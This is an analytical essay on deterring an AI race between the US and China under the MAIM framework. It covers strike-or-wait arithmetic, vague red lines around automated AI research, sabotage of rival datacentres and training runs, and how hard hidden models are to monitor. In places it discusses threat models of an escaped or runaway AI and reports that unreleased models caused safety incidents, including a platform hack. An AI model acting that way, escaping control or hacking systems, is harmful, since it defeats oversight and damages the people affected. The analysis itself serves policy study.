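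He also sets aside the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He regards near-universal mind control as fanciful and admits he would have no answer to it. More importantly, he says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. Submarines deter another government because it has cities to lose, but an escaped AI might not care about cities. His argument therefore does little to reassure a government whose main fear is that its rival will lose control of its AI.

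Fearon argues persuasively that the first country to build superintelligence could not be confident of disarming another great power. For China or Russia, this removes much of the risk of conquest from L but leaves the risk from a runaway AI unchanged.

Even a country that could win might choose not to try. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a country win, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win with almost no losses. If the United States could defeat China but would lose trade, resources and perhaps a few cities, it might prefer to leave China alone. Chinese leaders would then be depending on an American calculation that they could not control.

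### A gradual and uneven arrival

Mazarr doubts that any country will get the sudden lead that makes these dangers acute. In his view, "no single moment will offer a potential to impose absolute hegemony." He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than many advocates suggest, and at different times in different fields. AI may become superhuman at programming well before it can do much for biology or strategic decision-making, where causes interact in complicated and partly random ways. Scientists would still have to validate its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products.

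If this is right, a follower has time to notice that it is behind and respond without violence. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Mazarr's other claim that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block the attack. Blocking a great power's hackers and missiles would take a very large advantage. On a gradual path, that ability should also grow in stages, so the pressure on rivals to attack before they lose the chance would build slowly.

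Uneven progress is less reassuring than gradual progress. A leader that was superhuman only at cyber defence could take away its rival's cheapest means of sabotage, even though it would not dominate the world. Cyber tools also need no factories, so the delays that Mazarr and Fearon expect in the physical world would slow them less.

Mazarr accepts that a "single, profound threshold" could change his assessment. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate. But even if AI research were automated, software might improve very quickly while armies changed slowly, and a government that expected this would have less reason to panic at the first sign of recursive self-improvement.

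### Acting on a mistaken fear

Even if Fearon is right, a government could still strike, because it acts on its own estimate of L. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors draw this conclusion from Mueller's point about leaders' beliefs, arguing that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

The worst outcome can affect leaders' decisions even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose Chinese leaders think they would lose 50 if nuclear deterrence survived an American superintelligence and 1,000 if it did not. If they are 80% sure that it would survive, their expected loss is 240, of which 200 comes from the less likely outcome. With the earlier figures of 20 for the harm from striking and 50% for the chance that sabotage works, they would prefer striking to doing nothing once they thought an American superintelligence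 was more than 17% likely. If they were certain that deterrence would survive, the threshold would be 80%.

Uncertainty about whether an American first strike would work gives an American president a reason for restraint, but it gives Chinese leaders a reason for fear. China has the easier military problem, since a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack, but its leaders may not find that comforting if they believe they face an AI they cannot understand.

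Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race decisively. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he expects leaders on all sides to see that AI progress is gradual and uneven, and to be calmed by it. This expectation is the least secure part of his argument because it depends on how officials will read ambiguous evidence under pressure.

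### What China and Russia might want

Mazarr's summary of what is known about Chinese official thinking is fairly reassuring. He writes that most reports agree Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, think applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and see long-term advantages in open models that other countries adopt. This is second-hand evidence about experts, and it may not show what the leadership would conclude in a crisis.

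Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism weakens China's motive to strike for now. But if the sceptics are wrong, China might change its mind late, when its ability to sabotage is already shrinking and it has little time to check whether its fears are justified.

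Mueller gives a further reason for calm. China could choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering, learning from their results, and counting on being better at putting the technology to use. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because it would damage the source of China's own progress, but spying on them would be a priority. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private company had built.

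Theft could partly substitute for sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. Theft destroys nothing, so the victim has less reason to escalate.

A state can rely on fast following only while it has the means to keep up. Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with copies of the same models. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Have American AI Models Pulled Ahead Again?") that American companies are trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own computing power, data and training methods. If the companies succeed, they will protect the American lead but also weaken one of China's main reasons not to attack.

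Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would cease to be a great power. He gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives 42%. This is a personal judgement, but it shows how someone can take the motive seriously and still doubt that it would lead to an attack.

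Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. A country without a leading AI industry has no fast-follower strategy to protect, and it would lose little if the victim retaliated against its datacentres.

This is an inference from Russia's position, and Delaney offers no evidence that Russian leaders think this way. Russia's past behaviour also suggests another way it might respond if it feared American AI. When American missile defences seemed to threaten its deterrent, Russia developed new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon cites this as an example of how states restore their ability to retaliate.

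### How far informed estimates diverge

Even the present gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3% between the two countries' top models, the smallest on record.

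Two weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The firm then revised its index, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private test questions. By early December, according to Qi, Kimi was in twelfth place with 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Newer American models explain part of the change, but much of it came from the revised index. Qi thinks this index may reveal a gap that older tests missed, and suspects that AI's growing role in improving AI is helping the United States pull away.

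*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. On that measure, Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

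Forecasts differ much more than these measurements. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that these odds were not hugely different and that either was high enough to require a serious plan. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

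Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Christiano's estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

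Beliefs can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) says that about three months earlier he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away at the earliest, but he now expects it by 2030. One reason was seeing AI advance in areas where its answers can be checked, such as mathematics. A government that changed its mind as quickly could become much more willing to strike even if its rival had done nothing new.

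These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and Fearon's doubts about turning ability into power over a nuclear state apply equally to the early and late dates. But the forecasts do affect how a government should interpret the present gap. If Erdil's median is right, being 93 days behind may be only a commercial disadvantage for years. If Kokotajlo is right and automated research runs ten times faster, the same 93 days could soon amount to two and a half years of progress.

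## Do unclear red lines restrain a rival or invite a strike?

A government that fears a rival's lead still has to decide which step in the rival's research would justify an attack, and the rival has to guess which step that is.

### What a red line has to do

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the threatening state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two concern the threat, which the threatening state must be able and willing to carry out. The last two concern the rival, which must expect to lose more than it would gain and must care enough about costs and benefits for that to deter it.

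Abecassis illustrates the framework with Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about what it would do if China attacked the island, but the implied red line, the start of a large-scale attack, is fairly clear. China could hardly conquer Taiwan by force without crossing it, and everyone would notice if it did.

The main red line in MAIM, an intelligence recursion, is much harder to locate. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this fully autonomous AI research from today's AI-assisted research, but a laboratory could get most of the speed of a recursion while people still did some of the work. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a research project 100 times faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace. A project that once took 100 days now takes about 11, and the human work takes ten of them. The laboratory can then do research about nine times faster, close to the tenfold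 speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, without crossing the red line.

A laboratory may also approach a red line without meaning to. Abecassis points out that AI improves broadly, so a model built to program better will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve it after its initial training with new tools or further training, all of which a foreign government has to track from outside the laboratory.

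"Fully autonomous" is easy to communicate but hard to apply. If one person approves a list of experiments each week and AI does everything else, the laboratory can say that humans direct its research, but its rival may disagree.

### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means approaching a forbidden goal in steps so small that none seems worth a fight. Abecassis notes that strategists already face this problem in Ukraine and Taiwan. In AI it could happen without intent to deceive, because each new model speeds up its developers' research a little more than the last. Delaney writes in his IAPS review that a country could also do it by slowly adding computing power and enlarging its training runs.

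The strike-or-wait model shows how gradual progress can make the threat of a strike look empty until shortly before the threatened state carries it out. With the model's original numbers, the threshold for striking is a 40% chance of a decisive advantage. Suppose each new AI model raises that chance by three percentage points, starting from zero. Each step adds 3 to the threatened state's expected loss, while an attack brings a loss of 20, so no single step seems worth an attack. The fourteenth step, however, takes the chance to 42%, past the threshold. By then the leader has seen thirteen similar steps pass without a response, and it will probably expect the same again.

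A line close to the danger also leaves little time to respond. Abecassis calls the distance between an acceptable use of AI and a decisive one the "breakout" distance. In his example, the acceptable use is autonomous software development, and the decisive one is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He thinks waiting until a rival deploys AI capable of recursion means reacting at the last possible moment, which would require better monitoring and faster decisions than governments can realistically manage.

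### Has anyone crossed the line yet?

OpenAI publishes figures on how much of its own research AI now does. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

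The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Whether agents had crossed a red line drawn at "most research tasks" would therefore depend on which tasks a government counted.

Several thresholds could serve as a red line, and OpenAI had passed some of them by late 2026.

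| Possible red line | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents work more hours than human researchers | Passed; about three to one by mid-August |
| AI does research tasks that take a person a few days, under direction | Passed by September |
| AI finishes most two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | 46% in October |
| An automated researcher works under human supervision | Goal for March 2028 |
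| AI decides what to research, with no human direction | Not passed; people still set priorities |

Only the last row clearly matches an intelligence recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. OpenAI says its automated researcher would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 goal without crossing that line. The supervision is real for now. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention over the six months before the September report. But if that share falls steadily towards zero, there will be no clear month when supervision becomes a formality.

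A numerical threshold might make a red line clearer. Anthropic has one in its safety policy. The company counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Even people with inside information disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, then read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed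 that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra judged that it already had.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unlikely to decide whether a government goes to war, but the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, so a rival's spies would probably do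 worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### How long would a recursion last?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend recursion as a usable red line. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation with no human involvement. This is persuasive in the extreme case, because a government that saw such a fleet would not need to argue about what percentage of the work was automated. It would still need enough time to act, however.

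They attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion could take only days to weeks, and reply that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney also expects the process to be slow enough for China to notice an American recursion and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough could still surprise it. He thinks China may be caught off guard if progress is very fast, but that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is very slow. The line is therefore easiest to enforce when progress is slow, which is also when China needs it least.

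Cotra's arithmetic helps explain why the estimates differ so much. Cotra treats AI capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers' labour has to become 100 times more productive to make software progress ten times faster.

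This bottleneck slows a recursion, but the recursion could still be very short. In the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, 10,000 copies each work 100 times faster than a person. They would match a million researchers if they never got in one another's way. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that is a thousandfold increase in labour, which would make software progress about 32 times faster under the square-root rule.

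Suppose superintelligence is two years of ordinary progress away when the recursion starts. Suppose also that a threatened government needs eight weeks to notice the recursion, check its evidence, decide to act and carry out the sabotage.

| Speed-up | Length of the recursion | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 26 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 10 times | About 10 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 32 times | About 3 weeks | None |

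These figures leave out two opposing effects. New ideas may become harder to find, which would lengthen the recursion, but each generation of AI may also be better at research than the last, which would shorten it. Cotra thinks the second effect could be strong, and that naively extrapolating from current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. On that view, much of the dangerous progress could happen before research is fully autonomous, so a state that waited for full autonomy would lose part of its warning time.

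In the 32-fold case, a threatened state that waits for its rival to cross the line will be too late to launch a useful attack. It can only strike beforehand or do nothing, as in the simplest version of the strike-or-wait model, so the line no longer restrains it. If the recursion lasts six months, the same line gives the state a good reason to wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM proposes could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But Abecassis argues that the plan for getting those measures is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection, yet a state has trouble making that threat convincing if it cannot already tell when its rival has crossed the line. The state could threaten unrelated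 targets instead, but this would be closer to blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

### Can a vague threat restrain a rival?

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to law, where a deliberately loose word such as "reasonable" can still constrain behaviour. In Delaney's military example, nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

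Ambiguity can make a rival more careful. If a company doesn't know what level of automation might trigger an attack on its datacentres, it has a reason to stay well below the highest level it could reach. But such restraint would be harder than the comparisons suggest. A country gives up little by not attacking another's power grid, whereas a company that stays far from an unclear line in AI research gives up commercially valuable work every day. It is also harder for a laboratory to unlearn a discovery than for the Russian pilot to turn around when a fighter appears alongside.

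The legal comparison has a different weakness. Courts decide what "reasonable" means, their decisions set precedents, and both parties usually have to accept them. No court could tell Washington and Beijing whether an AI project had gone too far, so each government would interpret the line for itself, and the threatened one would do so while frightened.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague. They think a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be useless because the term has so little definite meaning. They propose that states keep explaining to each other how they would respond to specific developments, so that the lines become clearer over time. This would help with honest misunderstandings. If Chinese officials said they could tolerate AI that writes experimental code but not AI that chooses the experiments, American officials would have a better idea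 of where China's line is.

The two sides also have reasons to mislead each other. A threatened state benefits if its rival believes the red line comes earlier than it does, and the leader benefits from making its research sound more supervised than it is. The talks also have to keep up with the technology. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled, so a year-long negotiation could produce an agreement about a stage of AI development that both countries had already passed.

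A successful dialogue creates a different problem. Mueller warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that an explicit red line may let an opponent approach "in safety without quite touching it", whereas a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. He means threats to retaliate for attacks on AI projects, but the same is true of threats to attack the projects. If China threatened sabotage once AI did 90% of a laboratory's research, American companies could stop at 89% and expect to be safe.

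A precise red line needs a wide safety margin, because a rival may advance to just below it. A line at 90% automation loses most of its protection if 89% is nearly as dangerous, but it works as intended if the real danger begins much later and the rival stops at 89%. Mueller adds that precise commitments make a threat more credible, but that leaders dislike them because they want room for manoeuvre. Mueller also notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out explicit threats over the past decade. A state that announced a line and then let its rival cross it would make its next line less credible.

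### Sabotage as a signal

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if verbal warnings fail, early and limited sabotage can show that a rival has crossed a line. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate, and would not begin with a nuclear attack on American power stations.

A bluffing government is less likely to send this kind of signal than to make a statement, because the signal requires some sacrifice and risk. The signal can also interrupt salami slicing, because the leader learns at the fifth or sixth small step that the threatened state is no longer willing to wait.

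But the most attractive forms of sabotage communicate red lines poorly. If developers mistake subtle sabotage for an ordinary failure, they learn nothing about their rival's limits. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter developers no matter who carries it out. That is true of general deterrence, but a victim that cannot identify the attacker does not know whose red line it has crossed. Even a victim that can identify the attacker cannot tell from a failed training run whether the attacker objected to the model's size, its purpose or the amount of human supervision.

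The attacker can solve these problems by sabotaging openly and explaining why, but the victim may then see the sabotage as the start of a larger attack. Mueller warns that if a rival can tell who attacked its military capabilities, including AI with military uses, it may think the attacker is preparing for war.

Suppose American officials initially see a 5% chance that China is preparing a major attack. They think there is an 80% chance that China would first disable datacentres and their power supplies if it were preparing one, and a 10% chance that it would do so as a warning if it were not. When the datacentres go dark, the officials should raise their estimate of a coming attack to about 30%. This is still well below a critical risk of 60%, Ellsberg's term for the probability of attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. But if the United States could disarm China with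 few losses of its own and its critical risk were only 10%, China's warning would have made an American attack look like the better choice.

The United States is unlikely to be in that position against another nuclear power. The danger would be greater for military or cyber forces that the sabotage had made harder to use. American commanders might want to use them before another attack, even if the president believed the first was only a warning.

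The target affects how the victim interprets the signal. Corrupting one research model is easier to explain as a protest about AI than cutting power to a region with military bases. A message sent with the attack could also help, especially if the two governments had already discussed what such an attack would mean. Sabotage is therefore a better signal if the governments have already been talking, although Hendrycks and Khoja suggest it for the worst case, when other communication has failed.

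### Would a measured limit on capability be clearer?

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested a numerical limit on how capable AI may become. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits at all.

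They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in an essay eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

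According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A limit on loss would have to be very precise, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in what the models can do.

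Altman and Brockman propose a standard for companies, not a trigger for sabotage. But a government looking for a red line might be tempted to use a number that the leading companies had already accepted, and a number is easy to communicate.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with objections that matter even more for a red line between states. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company is not equivalent to 0.80 at another. Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

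A rival could therefore reach the danger without crossing the line, the first failure on Abecassis's checklist. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding good results, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Companies would stop just short of the limit and put their effort into something it does not measure, which would be an example of Mueller's trade-off.

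Computing power has already shifted in this way at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restrictions had the effect the company wanted on Astra but hardly changed the total amount of work.

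Shared tests would make the scores comparable, and Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. An American company might accept an American evaluator, but a red line between the two countries would require one whom the Chinese government trusted, and the company would be much less willing to let that person in.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis suggests moving the red line back to the physical resources that advanced AI requires, with limits on the production of advanced chips or on the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Large factories and datacentres are easier to find and count than changes in how a laboratory works. The limits would also come well before the danger, leaving more time for warnings and negotiation. He aims to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits.

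Governments would have to keep lowering such a limit as software improves. If capability is the product of computing power and software efficiency, as in Cotra's model, better software makes the same number of chips more dangerous every year. If software efficiency doubled annually, then after three years a datacentre an eighth of the permitted size could do what the largest permitted one could do at the start. Lowering the limit would mean asking companies to shut down equipment that was legal when they bought it.

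An early line also makes the threat harder to believe. Suppose a rival exceeds a limit on chips when the chance of a decisive advantage is only 5%. With the original numbers, the threatened state would lose 20 by striking and reduce its expected loss from the rival's advantage by only 2.5. It might attack anyway to protect its reputation, but the rival has good reason to doubt that it would. With a later line, closer to the danger, the threatened state would want to strike but might not have time.

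A prior agreement could make the early line more credible. If both governments had publicly accepted a limit on chips, exceeding it would break a promise, and other countries would be more willing to support sanctions or excuse limited sabotage. That would make it easier for the threatened government to respond and give it measures to try before it considered an attack.

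## What happens when neither side can see how close the other is?

A red line can restrain two governments only if each can tell whether the other has crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of that knowledge at first, and they think AI projects are relatively easy to spy on. Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in his AI Frontiers essay. He thinks governments will often misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence, and that these mistakes could lead to a needless attack or to the rival's victory.

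### Why AI progress is hard to watch

Computing power, chips and datacentres are the easiest parts of an AI project to track. Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on these, because progress also depends on new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. Unlike datacentres, these advances don't show up in satellite photographs. In one of his examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new architecture.

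Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 it released R1, which had taken far less money and infrastructure to develop than the leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said it surprised them.

DeepSeek's R1 model shows that anyone who judged a laboratory by its hardware could badly underrate it. The case is weaker evidence about a race to superintelligence, because R1 helped a follower catch up and did not give a leader a decisive advantage. DeepSeek also ended the surprise by publishing the model. A government seeking dominance would keep such a breakthrough secret, so its rivals might not learn of it for much longer.

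Rapid AI progress makes the problem worse. Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Intelligence services could be too slow even for a longer recursion. In the earlier ten-week example, the threatened government had only two weeks to spare, and its analysts could use those up arguing over ambiguous reports.

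They would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, with more in allied countries, and some work at several sites. A recursion could go unnoticed at any of them, and any of them could cause a false alarm. If 12 harmless laboratories each have a 10% chance of looking dangerous in a given year, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. The need for huge datacentres reduces this problem, since few organisations can afford them.

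Arnold thinks China has the easier task for now. American laboratories have lax security and operate in an open society, whereas Chinese ones have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies often publish their models, which lets American analysts examine them directly.

Each side could spy to learn how close the other is, but spying can provoke the rival and help the spy catch up. Arnold points out that monitoring a rival's research is hard to separate from stealing it. A developer that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder came to measure its progress, copy its model or prepare to corrupt a training run. The Cold War superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that a few botched missions almost led to dangerous escalation.

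Theft may calm the follower by narrowing the gap, but it gives the leader more reason to hide its next model. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their progress look slower, because a project that seems weak is less likely to attract sabotage.

### No equivalent of a nuclear test

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet Union tested its bomb secretly in Kazakhstan in 1949, but in the following days and weeks British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Rehman doubts that intelligence services will have anything comparable when a state first deploys superintelligence, or that they could tell when a recursion had properly begun.

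Even after the radioactive samples, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their atomic monopoly had ended. They accepted it only after seeing further intelligence. Officials may dismiss a true warning that they would rather not hear, which complicates Arnold's picture of frightened governments that act too soon.

Rehman expects people to take even longer to recognise superintelligence, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. A government might therefore ignore good evidence for months, then panic when it accepts that evidence with little time left to act.

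### False alarms and missed alarms

Because a missed alarm could let a rival gain lasting dominance, Arnold expects governments to risk false alarms and attack on doubtful evidence.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival's project is an intelligence recursion. They watch for a warning sign, such as a sudden shift of computing power to internal research. The sign appears in 80% of recursions and 10% of harmless projects.

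Among 2,000 such projects, 100 would be recursions and 1,900 would be harmless. The sign would appear in 80 of the recursions and 190 of the harmless projects. So if the analysts see the sign, the chance that the project is a recursion is 80 in 270, or about 30%.

This example assumes that a recursion will bring a decisive advantage unless someone stops it, and that the threatened state cannot wait for better evidence. With the earlier figures, a state that expects to lose 100 from the rival's dominance attacks if it sees more than a 40% chance that the rival's project is a recursion. A state that expects to lose 400 attacks above 10%. At 30%, only the second, more frightened state attacks, and about 70% of its attacks would hit a harmless project even though its analysts had read the evidence correctly.

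The frightened state would also act on weaker evidence. Suppose a less reliable sign appears in another 15 of the 100 recursions and another 114 of the 1,900 harmless projects. A project that shows only this sign has a 12% chance of being a recursion, which is still above the state's threshold. By acting on either sign, the state would attack 95 recursions instead of 80, but also 304 harmless projects instead of 190.

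More evidence helps if there is time to collect it. If a second sign is as reliable as the first and independent of it, a project that shows both has a 77% chance of being a recursion. A state that waited for both signs would attack only 19 harmless projects, but it would miss 36 recursions instead of 20. A government that fears missing a recursion most may therefore refuse to wait.

The signs may not be independent. A company preparing a cloud service buys chips, builds datacentres and signs power contracts at about the same time, so analysts who treat these as three separate warnings will become far too confident.

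The conclusion also depends on what the analysts believed beforehand. The table uses the original sign, which appears in 80% of recursions and 10% of harmless projects.

| Belief before the sign | Belief after the sign | State with a 40% threshold | State with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | Holds back | Holds back |
| 5% | 30% | Holds back | Attacks |
| 10% | 47% | Attacks | Attacks |
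| 20% | 67% | Attacks | Attacks |

A rise in background suspicion from 5% to 10% is enough to make even the calmer state attack. Two governments could also see the same evidence and reach opposite decisions because one started out more suspicious.

Secrecy makes it harder for even a harmless laboratory to reassure a suspicious rival. With the original sign, analysts who see nothing unusual can lower their estimate from 5% to about 1%. If better concealment means that only 40% of recursions show the sign, they can lower the estimate only to about 3%.

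### What outsiders could see in 2026

The most capable AI models are often available only to their developers. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. Before releasing a model, engineers reduce its running costs and train it to refuse harmful requests. Meanwhile, the developer's staff use it for their own work, including AI research.

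A two-month delay would last for most of the ten-week recursion in the earlier example, so a government that relied on public releases might not see the first model from a recursion until it was nearly over.

The gap may have widened since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that people there were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

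In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half thought companies would keep these models internal, and only 20% expected companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would hold back their strongest models and sell cheaper models trained to imitate them (distillation). Rivals who tested the public versions would then underestimate the company's strongest models.

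*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors all reveal information about a released system. Information about internal systems can also get out, although the paper argues that internal use generates no such signals. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed Anthropic's Mythos model. In August, the company's own risk report disclosed that it had a stronger one, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

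Companies also like to show what their hidden models can do. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition months before its planned release. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Accidents can also reveal what hidden models can do. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

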